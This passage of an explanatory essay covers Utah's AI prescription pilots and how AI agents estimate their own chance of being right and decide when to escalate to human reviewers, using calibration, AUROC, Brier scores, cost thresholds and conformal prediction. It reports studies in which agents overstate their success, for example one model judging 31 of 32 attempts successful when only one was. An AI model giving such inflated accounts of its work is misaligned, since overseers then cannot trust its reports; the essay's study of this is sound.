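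The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the AI had to carry out the checks the board described. They added that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor was approving every renewal. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that Doctronic made a similar defence and promised that doctors would stay involved after the first phase.

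The state's best argument applies only to phase one. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in adult medicine, accepted that doctors were reviewing renewals for now, but objected to the plan to let the AI approve them later without a doctor's review at the time. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group, which also discusses new proposals.

A separate dispute concerns federal law, since Utah can waive only its own rules. The FDA is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical care, and it required the makers of IDx-DR to run a trial before selling their system. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate. They would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

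### Data the agent never sees

Metformin, a common diabetes drug, is on Doctronic's list. Doctors check the kidney function of people who take it, because the drug can build up dangerously if the kidneys fail. A patient with early kidney failure may feel well, answer every question honestly and collect her tablets on time. Her answers and her Surescripts record don't conflict, so the AI has no reason to escalate.

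Jaiswal and colleagues raised this problem in JAMA Internal Medicine in August 2026. Nonalgorithmic reports that they found no evidence in the public documents that the system could access laboratory results or doctors' notes. They wrote that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

State officials had already considered the issue in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026. They agreed that a full medical record can contain information missing from a list of filled prescriptions, such as test results, new diagnoses and a specialist's decision to stop a drug. They also conceded that this information matters most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's patients have.

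The officials' defence was that human prescribers often lack the patient's record too. Doctors covering for a colleague may approve a queue of refills with little review, and telehealth companies renew drugs for people whose records they have never seen. A Utah pharmacist can give an emergency refill without reaching the prescriber. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, so strictly requiring the record might exclude the people who most need an easier way to get their medicine. But the officials acknowledged that some of these comparisons are weak. A pharmacist at least talks to the patient and may remember them, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient.

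The memorandum set out three options for Utah: require Doctronic to obtain each patient's record or arrange a free video appointment, require the company only to recommend these steps and document why patients declined, or leave the pilot unchanged. The officials recommended the second option. They reasoned that requiring the record would add little safety because the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring.

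That reasoning doesn't fit the list, which besides metformin includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, both of which need blood tests for safe use. The memorandum itself proposed laboratory tests for several permitted drugs. Patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would answer questions about bleeding before each refill and be sent to a doctor if any answer was worrying. They would start with a 30-day supply, see a doctor after about 90 days and then twice a year, and need current test results on file before the AI could release the drug. For chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug that can upset the body's salts, the system would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

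These proposals are a partial answer to Jaiswal and colleagues. A rule can't be applied to a bad kidney result that the system never receives, but it can be triggered when there is no result at all. IDx-DR likewise returns nothing for an unreadable image. If the scope required a recent kidney test for metformin, the patient with early kidney failure would reach a doctor because her test was missing. Many healthy patients would be escalated with her, which the officials wanted to avoid, but this seems reasonable for drugs where a hidden problem could do serious harm.

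The officials also wanted to change Doctronic's terms of service, which disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped most claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In August, Jaiswal and colleagues found that the terms still included a cap on damages. Utah now bars companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to self-insure or buy malpractice insurance.

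### From renewals to first prescriptions

*Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Utah added several pilots and brought in outside evaluators in October 2026. August AI will handle renewals, and Expect Fitness will offer physical therapy exercises. The biggest change is Nolla Health's system, which can diagnose acne and prescribe a drug the patient has never taken. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) says this is the first such arrangement authorised by any state, and that doctors still review every case. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the state's experiment.

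Starting a drug is riskier than continuing one, because nobody yet knows how the patient will react. The state has therefore set a much narrower scope. Nolla's AI may prescribe only a few creams and gels. It must stop or escalate if the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, has severe acne, or has a condition that makes the drugs unsafe.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
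| What the AI may prescribe | Renewals of about 190 common drugs | Renewals of psychiatric drugs | First prescriptions for mild to moderate acne |
| Review before sending | One doctor, for 250 prescriptions in each drug group | One doctor, for 250 requests | Two doctors, for hundreds of cases |
| Agreement needed to move on | No figure in the signed agreement | Over 98% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |
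| Review after sending | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Weekly |
| Long-term checks | 5–10% of renewals a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% of cases a month |

Nolla must report any serious harm or critical failure within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every prescription in advance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects outside auditors to examine the system's decisions and try to break its safeguards. Outside evaluators will vet new proposals before approval, and about 40 were awaiting review when the state briefed the medical board.

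Nolla's ban on missed hard stops is stricter than an agreement rate, because an AI could reach 95% agreement even if several pregnant patients received a drug they should not have had. But hundreds of ordinary cases may include very few patients who should trigger a stop. If ten patients are pregnant and the AI catches all ten, it could still miss about a quarter of pregnant patients in the long run. An outside evaluator could estimate the miss rate far better by testing the system on several hundred invented patients, each with a reason to stop.

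## How an agent can estimate its chance of being right

A written scope excludes only the cases that someone has recognised as risky. To catch other errors, such as the 10 wrong returns that remained after the accounting firm excluded partnerships, the agent needs to estimate its chance of being right on each case. The estimate can come from the probabilities inside its language model, from a number it gives when asked, or from something outside the model that examines the task or the finished work. In most of the recent experiments, the estimates were too high, and many barely distinguished right work from wrong.

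### What makes an estimate useful

Suppose the accounting agent gives every one of its 5,000 returns a 98% chance of being right. It gets 4,900 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. But if the firm has time to review only 150 returns, these estimates don't help it choose which ones, and a random selection will catch about 3 of the 100 errors. Suppose a second agent makes exactly the same errors but gives the 150 partnership returns a 40% chance of being right and all the others 99.8%. It is just as well calibrated, and the firm finds 90 errors by reviewing the 150 returns with the lowest estimates.

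The second agent is better at discrimination, which means giving right answers higher estimates than wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The first agent scores 0.5 and the second 0.94.

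To measure calibration, testers often use the expected calibration error. They sort cases into bands by confidence, such as 80–90%, and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of cases that turned out right:

expected calibration error = sum over bands of (share of cases in band) × |average confidence − share right|

Both agents score almost exactly 0, where 0 is a perfect score. The result depends partly on where the tester draws the bands, as ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*.

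The Brier score needs no bands. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated chance of being right and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance is q, the expected score on a case is:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Lower scores are better, so an agent gets its best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. The second term shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1, so an agent also scores better if it can tell safe cases from doubtful ones. The first accounting agent scores 0.0196 and the second 0.0092. Both scores look excellent only because errors are rare, so a tester should compare an agent's score with what it would get by always giving its average accuracy. That baseline score is 0.0196 here, the same as the first agent's.

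Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex judge code changes that the same model had written. Its calibration error was 0.42. A standard rescaling formula cut this to 0.01, but rescaling lowers the estimates without changing their order, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58. The deployer would then have an accurate estimate of how often the agent fails, but still very little idea which cases to escalate.

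### Where the estimate comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Software can use these probabilities to measure the model's confidence, for example by comparing the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. This takes almost no extra computation, but it measures confidence in the next token rather than whether the answer is right. A model can give a high probability to the wrong dose, and its confidence can also drop simply because there are two correct ways to phrase the right one. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) adds that many commercial services release the probabilities only after the answer is complete, or not at all.

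A deployer can get a stated confidence, such as 85%, from any model by asking for one in the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that language models could predict, with some success, which questions they would answer correctly. Some models are now good at this on short questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions with four options each. Guessing at random and stating 25% each time gives a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five of the models scored worse than random guessing.

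An agent may also give the same estimate whatever the task. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a small model that had not been trained to give estimates answered exactly 0.50 before each of 64 tasks.

An agent can also do the same task several times and use the share of runs that reach the same answer as its estimate, though this takes more computing. For written answers, software can first group those that mean the same thing. Repetition cannot expose an error that the agent makes every time, and using different models may not help much. Kaddour and colleagues had three models from different companies forecast whether they would solve each of 100 coding tasks. All three made the same forecast on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were correct.

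Researchers can also estimate the chance of being right from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They record activations on cases whose outcomes they know, then train a small classifier to turn them into a probability that the model is right. Shaikh describes one such classifier that estimates from a single run how much repeated answers would differ in meaning, so the model doesn't have to answer repeatedly. However, the deployer needs access to the model's internals, which most commercial developers don't give. The classifier also learns only the patterns in its training cases, and a new version of the model may not share them.

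A separate model can predict success from the task itself. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapted a method that examiners use to score school tests:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

An agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task if its ability equals the task's difficulty, and about an 88% chance if its ability is two units higher. Ge and colleagues estimated each agent's ability from its results on other tasks. They predicted a new task's difficulty from its description, the surrounding code, the tests and an expert's solution. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, the resulting predictions of success had an AUROC of 0.76.

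A working agent could not match the AUROC of 0.76, because it has no expert solution to consult. With the task description alone, the AUROC was about 0.72. Both figures overstate how much the method would help a deployer choose among one agent's cases, because they combine results from strong and weak agents. A predictor that gave each agent its own average success rate on every task scored 0.66, although it would be no better than chance at ranking any single agent's tasks.

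The last source is a tool that checks the finished work, such as a program's tests or the diagnostics in tax software, and usually returns a pass or a fail. This is often the best evidence because it doesn't depend on the model's opinion of its own work. However, a tool checks only what someone has specified. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, checked an AI's mathematical proofs with Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Two of the proofs were valid but solved the wrong problem. In one, the problem as written accidentally allowed a quantity to be zero, which made it trivial. Similarly, a tax return can have correct arithmetic but omit a source of income.

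### Estimates before the work

An early estimate saves the most effort, because the agent can escalate a case without working on it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to forecast their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, although most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. Newer and larger models generally did not rank them more accurately, except in Anthropic's Claude family.

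Barkan and colleagues then tested whether the models would become more cautious after failing. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. They chose tasks so that the model could solve about half, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious but no better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as many as before and made roughly nothing. The models' choices were reasonable given their own estimates, so their overconfidence was what cost them money. The researchers had to switch off the models' step-by-step reasoning for these two experiments because a model could otherwise have solved the task before forecasting.

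More recent models are still overconfident. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested agents on two sets of command-line tasks. The forecasts of GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, were 13 percentage points too high on the easier set and 15 on the harder one. The forecasts of two models small enough to run on a personal device were 22 to 41 points too high. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

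The gap between forecasts and results was even wider in research mathematics. Khaitan and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis (the study of curved shapes using differential equations) that it had at least a 50% chance of solving in one or two sessions. After the researchers removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model's average forecast for these was 62%, but it solved 9 of them, or 10%, in about three weeks. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% for every problem.

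Its ranking was much better, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. The ranking was therefore useful for deciding which problems to try first, even though the high estimates were far too high. The way the model chose the problems probably widened the gap between its estimates and the results. If its estimates contain random errors, the problems it rates highly will include many that it has overrated. An agent that signs only its most confident cases selects them in the same way, so its deployer should check calibration on the cases it signs.

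### Estimates during the work

An agent has more evidence for its estimate once it has opened the files and tried something. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new estimate after every step of a set of software repairs. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their estimates rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve but also rose, more slowly, on tasks they failed, so their discrimination improved at first but was worse at the end than at the start. Most of the OpenAI models improved modestly.

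Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, but it was no more useful in practice. A quarter of the way through its attempts, the model put its chance of success at 58% on average. By three quarters of the way through, its average estimate had fallen to 17%, below its true success rate of 27%. But its estimates fell further on attempts that succeeded, by 46 points on average, than on those that failed, by 38. A deployer that escalated whenever confidence dropped would have escalated nearly every attempt.

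Some estimates look informative only because failed attempts tend to run longer. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* describes a baseline that uses only the number of steps the agent has taken. Over a whole run, this baseline's ranking can match or beat that of a confidence signal. A fair test therefore has to compare estimates made at the same step.

Shaikh's method, Bayesian Self-Escalation, keeps a running estimate from the token probabilities. A small "junior" model starts a task with an estimate based on its past success rate. Each new token produces a signal, such as the model's hesitation over it, and the software updates the odds of success:

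new odds = old odds × (frequency of this signal in successful runs / frequency in failed runs)

Suppose the junior model usually solves 60% of such tasks, so the odds start at 1.5 to 1. A signal that is twice as common in failed runs as in successful ones halves the odds to 0.75, a probability of 43%. A second such signal lowers it to 27%. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the junior model stops and passes the task and its notes to a stronger "senior" model. The software has to learn the signal frequencies from earlier runs with known outcomes, because hesitation does not mean the same thing in every model. The calculation also treats each signal as independent. In real text, one difficult passage can cause hesitation over many tokens in a row, so the calculation counts much the same evidence several times.

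Shaikh tested the idea on 257 short programming tasks with two small models, which solved 62% and 81% of them. Instead of the formula, the test used a simpler statistical model fitted to running averages of three signals. The AUROC rose from 0.51 near the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end. From about a quarter to just over halfway through an answer, the latest signals were almost useless for predicting whether it would succeed, and for a while failing answers looked more confident than successful ones. The running estimate held steady because it kept the earlier evidence.

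With a threshold of 50%, the junior model handed 37% of the tasks to the senior model, on average 29% of the way through its answer, and the pair solved 75% of all the tasks. The pair used about 2% less computing than the junior model alone, because stopping answers early saved slightly more computing than the senior model used. But the estimate is least reliable early in an answer, when stopping saves the most. The test also covered only one pair of models, on tasks far shorter than a tax return, so it gives some evidence that the idea can work but doesn't show much about how well it would work for a sign-off.

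### Estimates after the work

An agent should find it easiest to judge its work after finishing, when it can inspect the whole result. Kaddour and colleagues compared estimates made before and after the work on 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. They also tested telling the model to look for bugs before giving its final estimate. The table gives each model's average estimate, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Tasks solved | Before | After | After looking for bugs |
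|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Seeing the finished work did not make any of the models better at telling successes from failures, and it may have made them worse, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code raises the model's confidence. In one case, a change that failed its tests had added a missing field to a library catalogue's search. An ordinary review gave the change an 85% chance of being correct. A review that looked for bugs found that another part of the program would still leave the field out of the results, and gave the change a 25% chance.

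Asking GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs lowered its estimates by almost the same amount on good and bad work, which simple rescaling could have done with less computation. The other two models lowered their estimates more on bad work, so for them the instruction may have added information. In Barkan and colleagues' study, several Claude models also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the researchers asked them to reconsider the answers they had submitted.

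Some agents overestimate the quality of their finished work, while others underestimate it. In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents rebuilt whole programs and then predicted the programs' scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated by about 20 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes predicted scores in the mid-90s for programs that passed less than half of the tests. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated, by more than 10 points. It predicted 86% for two programs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. An agent like that would cause needless escalations, which take time but are safer than missed ones. However, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each predicted about 70% on one program where they scored 7% and 14.5%.

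Weaker models can be poor judges of their own work. Suvarna and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B assess 32 of its own attempts at one task, only one of which had succeeded. It judged 31 of them successful. GLM-5.2, given the same attempts, picked the successful one. Across the easier set of tasks, an attempt chosen at random was correct 42% of the time. Using Qwen3.5-9B to choose raised this to 54%, and using GLM-5.2 raised it to 65%, while a perfect judge would have reached 85%. A deployer with a weaker agent may therefore do better to have a stronger model estimate the agent's chance of success.

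Some apparent overconfidence comes from errors in the test, since an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks from τ-bench, most agents' calibration improved.

### Errors that the estimate cannot reveal

An agent can give an accurate estimate and still miss a case it should have escalated, because it never received the fact that mattered. Suppose an agent renews metformin prescriptions in Utah, and 1 in 200 patients with an apparently normal file has kidney damage that the file doesn't show. If the agent gives each of these patients a 99.5% chance of a safe renewal, it is perfectly calibrated, but it will also sign every dangerous renewal. Better calibration can't help, because the agent has no information that distinguishes the patients with kidney damage from the others.

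Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, propose estimating the chance that help would improve the answer, rather than the chance that the answer is right. In their example, an agent confidently declares that a patient with Alzheimer's disease is healthy. It reaches the right diagnosis only after it consults a clinician, who carries out further tests. The agent's confidence in its first answer did not indicate whether those tests were worth doing. Nobody learns whether help would have changed an answer unless the agent asks for it, so Kiyani and colleagues have the agent ask in a small random share of the cases in which it would normally act alone, and use the results to improve the estimate.

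The models in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' study recognised some gaps in their knowledge. When asked the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, they usually put their chance of being right at 25%, the figure for a pure guess. That question is obviously impossible to answer from memory, but an agent may miss a less obvious gap, such as a bank account left off a tax return that looks complete.

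Estimates based on past results are reliable only if new cases resemble old ones. Even a change in the mix of cases can make them wrong. If partnership returns rise from 3% of the accounting firm's work to 10%, the agent that always gives 98% will be right only 94% of the time. The agent that gives 40% for partnerships stays calibrated, but neither agent has any basis for its estimate if the firm starts taking trusts. When Ge and colleagues predicted success on SWE-bench Pro without using any results from that benchmark, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67. Such a predictor still returns a precise-looking number for a case unlike anything in its data, so the deployer needs a separate check for unfamiliar cases or a written scope that excludes them.

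The hardest errors to handle are those that corrupt both the answer and the agent's estimate of whether it is right. If an agent misreads a tax rule, it may fill in the return according to the misreading, check it against the same misreading, and find nothing wrong. Repeating the work produces the same answer, and the token probabilities don't indicate any uncertainty. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, one agent estimated before starting that it had a 45% chance of correctly making a change to a web browser, because it wasn't sure of the exact name of a setting. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a finished change that looked sensible, but the change failed.

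An outside check can expose such an error if it draws on different evidence, such as tests that someone else wrote or a record that the agent did not use. Without one, a threshold on confidence can make things worse. Shaikh simulated a junior model and increased the share of its failures that produced the same signals as its successes. When that share was 30%, the pair's accuracy fell from 95% to 86%. The junior model also escalated only 37% of cases, down from 47%, because more of its mistakes looked safe to keep.

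## When to sign and when to escalate

Suppose an agent estimates a 97% chance that it has prepared a tax return correctly. Whether it should sign depends on the harm a mistake would cause and the expense of having someone check. If the estimate is reliable, a short calculation gives the threshold above which the agent should sign. It is harder to decide which harms and expenses to count, show that a threshold achieves its intended error rate, and get a language model to apply it.

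### The cost rule

Let p be the agent's chance of being right on a case, w the cost of a wrong sign-off, and c the cost of a review. If the agent signs, the expected cost is (1 − p)w. If it escalates to a reviewer who never makes mistakes, the cost is c. Signing is cheaper when (1 − p)w is less than c, which means:

p > 1 − c/w

Suppose a review costs the accounting firm $50 (c) and a wrong return costs it $5,000 (w). Then c/w is 0.01, so the agent should sign a return only if it has more than a 99% chance of being correct. The firm's 5,000 returns, 100 of which are wrong, illustrate the value of this rule.

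| Policy | Cost of reviews | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign everything | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Review everything | $250,000 | $0 | $250,000 |
| Escalate the 150 partnership returns | $7,500 | $50,000 | $57,500 |

The agent gets 40% of partnership returns right and 99.8% of the others, so the rule leads to the third policy. Reviewing the other 4,850 returns as well would cost $242,500 and prevent only $50,000 of errors. An agent that gave itself a 98% chance of being right on every return would escalate them all, because 98% is below the threshold. Being able to tell hard returns from easy ones saves the firm $192,500, even if both agents make the same errors.

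Reviewers make mistakes too. If they get a share e of the escalated cases wrong, escalating costs c + ew, and the agent should sign when:

p > 1 − c/w − e

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives this version for software that reads invoices and bank statements. If e is 2%, the firm's threshold falls from 99% to 97%, because escalating a doubtful return removes less of the risk. The value of e should be the reviewers' error rate on the cases they receive, which may be harder than average. If the accountants get one in ten partnership returns wrong, their 15 errors add $75,000 and raise the total to $132,500, which is still far cheaper than letting the agent sign those returns.

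One agent may need several confidence thresholds, because some of its mistakes would do more harm than others. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied software that predicts whether the Columbia River is warm enough to harm salmon. They assumed that missing a warm day is 100 times as bad as asking for a review, and that a false alarm is three times as bad. If the reviewer is always right, the software should declare a day safe without review only if it is more than 99% sure, but it can raise an alarm without review if it is more than 67% sure. An agent that reviews code could likewise need more certainty to approve a change than to reject it.

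Their results also show how hard it is to apply a very high threshold. Yu and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate the risk of error from six kinds of signal. It ranked errors slightly better than the software's own confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869. But decisions based on it led to a greater loss, equivalent to 0.567 reviews per day against 0.416. The model had to recognise a 1% risk after training on 1,195 days that included only about 100 errors. It sent 44% of days to review, compared with 31% when decisions used the software's confidence alone. When they repeated the comparison with 12 other prediction models, the extra signals helped with only six.

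### When reviewers run out of time

The rule assumes that someone is free to review every escalated case. If the firm can review only 100 returns, it should choose the ones where a review saves the most, which may not be the ones most likely to be wrong. A return with a 10% chance of a $1,000 error has an expected loss of $100, while one with a 2% chance of a $50,000 error has an expected loss of $1,000. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that priority should depend on whether a review can help. An accountant who also lacks the missing bank statement may be unable to correct the return.

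Lonkar argues that a system is not fit to work alone if no threshold keeps both the errors and the workload within limits set in advance, and that nobody should relax the threshold after seeing the test results. A shortage of reviewers can tempt a deployer to lower the threshold until the queue is manageable.

### What the rule leaves out

The cost of an error should include the harm to everyone it affects, but a deployer may count only what it expects to pay. Suppose only one in ten clients with a wrong return would recover the loss from the accounting firm. The firm's expected cost per error is then $500, and its threshold falls from 99% to 90%. The gap could easily be this large, since Caparo and Hotson show that people can suffer from careless work and still have no successful claim. An error may also harm people who were never clients, such as partners whose own returns rely on the partnership's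 figures.

American negligence law has a formula with the same structure, but it counts harm to others. In United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a barge broke loose and sank while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is careless to skip a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. If the precaution is a review, this means c < (1 − p)w, which is also the condition for escalating. A deployer that leaves its clients' losses out of w could therefore follow its own threshold and still be negligent. However, courts rarely apply the formula to professionals, because they usually judge them by accepted practice.

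Some duties apply however little a mistake would cost. If a wrong return cost only $100, the rule would let the agent sign any return that was more than 50% likely to be right. But an accountant who thought a return was 40% likely to be wrong could hardly call it competent work, even if the mistake was cheap to correct. The rule also treats one $1 million loss as no worse than a thousand losses of $1,000, although the single loss might ruin someone. People also disagree about what dollar value, if any, to assign to a death.

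A deployer can deal with these cases by setting limits that no saving can override. Lonkar proposes a maximum rate for each critical kind of error, such as a wrong amount or a payment recorded as a receipt. The system may act alone only if tests show, with a stated level of confidence, that it is within every limit, so an excellent score on names and dates can't make up for a bad one on amounts. The hard stops in a written scope set similar limits for individual cases, and the cost rule applies only to what remains.

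### Chow's rule and the curve of risk against coverage

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the cost rule to 1970, when C. K. Chow studied systems that sort items into categories and can refuse to choose. Chow's rule sets the cost of an error at 1 and the cost of a refusal at c, so the system answers only if its most likely answer has a probability above 1 − c. This is the cost rule with w equal to 1 and a perfect reviewer. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the cost of a refusal varies from case to case.

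The estimates don't have to be accurate everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if c is 0.2, the system answers whenever the probability is above 80%, so it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. But Chow assumed that the system knows the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule performs badly when the estimates are far off and proposed a separate threshold for each category.

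Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons to refuse a case. It may be ambiguous, because the available facts fit more than one answer, or it may be unlike anything the system has learned from. A confidence threshold suits ambiguous cases, but a system can be very confident and wrong about an unfamiliar one. Yu and colleagues therefore added a check that compared each day's readings with the training data and set the risk of error to at least 50% if they were too different. When they applied the software to ten other river stations, the check flagged every day's readings. Sending everything to reviewers was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but only if the reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time.

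A deployer that doesn't want to quantify the harm of errors can instead plot selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. The accounting agent's risk is 2% at full coverage and about 0.2% at 97% coverage. If an agent's confidence is unrelated to its errors, the curve is flat, and escalating more cases doesn't reduce the risk in the rest. If an agent makes some of its errors with very high confidence, a stricter threshold can even increase the risk, because it removes correct work and leaves those errors as a larger share of what the agent signs.

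### Choosing a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

A deployer could choose the lowest threshold that met its target on past cases, but that threshold may have done well by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give a method that allows for this:

1. Collect cases with known answers that the system has not trained on, and sort them by the system's confidence.
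2. Try a threshold in the middle of the list and count the errors among the cases above it.
3. Calculate the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few errors.
4. If that rate is below the target, try a lower threshold, which lets the system answer more cases. Otherwise, try a higher one.
5. Keep halving the range until one threshold is left, which takes about 13 tries for 5,000 cases.

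Each try is another chance to succeed by luck, so the method divides the permitted risk of a false guarantee equally among the tries. If the guarantee may fail at most once in 1,000 uses, each of the 13 tries gets a thirteenth of that risk.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on a program that sorted small photographs into ten categories with 93.5% accuracy. They asked for an error rate of at most 1%, with 99.9% confidence. The program then answered 78.6% of the test images, declined the rest, and got 0.92% of its answers wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 96% and got 4.9% of those wrong. The method can also be used on agents, whose work is far more varied, because it requires only a ranking of cases by confidence and a reliable record of which ones the agent got right.

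Similarly, with 10 errors in 4,850 signed returns, the accounting firm can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 0.35%. Strictly, it should repeat the check on new returns, because it decided to exclude partnerships after looking at these.

A guarantee may also leave the agent with far fewer cases to sign off on. *READY or Not* (2026), a test of agents for business use, also applies a 95% bound to decide whether a policy qualifies. On average across hundreds of policies, about half of the cases went to human review.

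### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction lets the agent give more than one answer for each case. The set of answers contains the right one with a probability chosen in advance, such as 95%.

Suppose an agent decides whether workers are employees or contractors for tax purposes. The deployer takes 99 past cases with known answers and scores each by how unlikely the agent considered the right answer. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the 95th as a cutoff. For a new worker, the set includes every answer that scores no higher than the cutoff. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of falling in the first 95. That chance is the same however accurate the agent is, although an inaccurate agent will often include both answers.

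The agent can sign if the set contains exactly one answer and escalate if it doesn't. But the 95% guarantee applies to all the cases together, including those the agent escalates. A set that contains both "employee" and "contractor" can't be wrong, so every error falls among the other cases. If the agent escalates half of the workers for this reason, its selective risk on the rest could be as high as 10%. A deployer that wants a guarantee about the cases the agent signs is better off with Geifman and El-Yaniv's method.

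### Why no useful guarantee covers every case

All these guarantees hold on average. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, applied conformal prediction to a spam filter with a target error rate of 5%. Over eight trials, the error rate averaged 5.75% overall, but 3.64% for ordinary email and 9.06% for spam. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25.

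A patient would rather have a 95% guarantee for people exactly like them, which is the statistical counterpart of judging each piece of work separately. Vovk proved that no method can usefully offer this without assumptions about the data, as did Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*. An agent that judges whether a prescription renewal is safe shows why:

1. A patient arrives with a combination of age, weight and test results that has never occurred before. The records of similar patients all suggest that the renewal is safe.
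2. Imagine a world identical to ours except that the drug is dangerous for people with almost exactly this combination. They are so rare that the agent's records would almost certainly be the same in that world.
3. With the same records, the agent gives the same answer in both worlds. If it answers "safe", it is wrong in the imagined one.
4. A guarantee without assumptions has to hold in every possible world, so the agent must allow for both answers, which means escalating.
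5. Someone could imagine such a world for almost any other patient, so the agent has to escalate nearly everyone.

For a 95% guarantee, Vovk's theorem requires each possible answer to be in the set at least 95% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, the agent can leave out "safe" in at most 5% of cases and "unsafe" in at most 5%, so it can sign at most 10%. If the agent is predicting a number, such as a blood pressure, the range generally has to be infinitely wide. More data doesn't help, because some combinations will always be too rare to show up in the records. The exception is a case that recurs exactly, because the agent can check what happened the other times.

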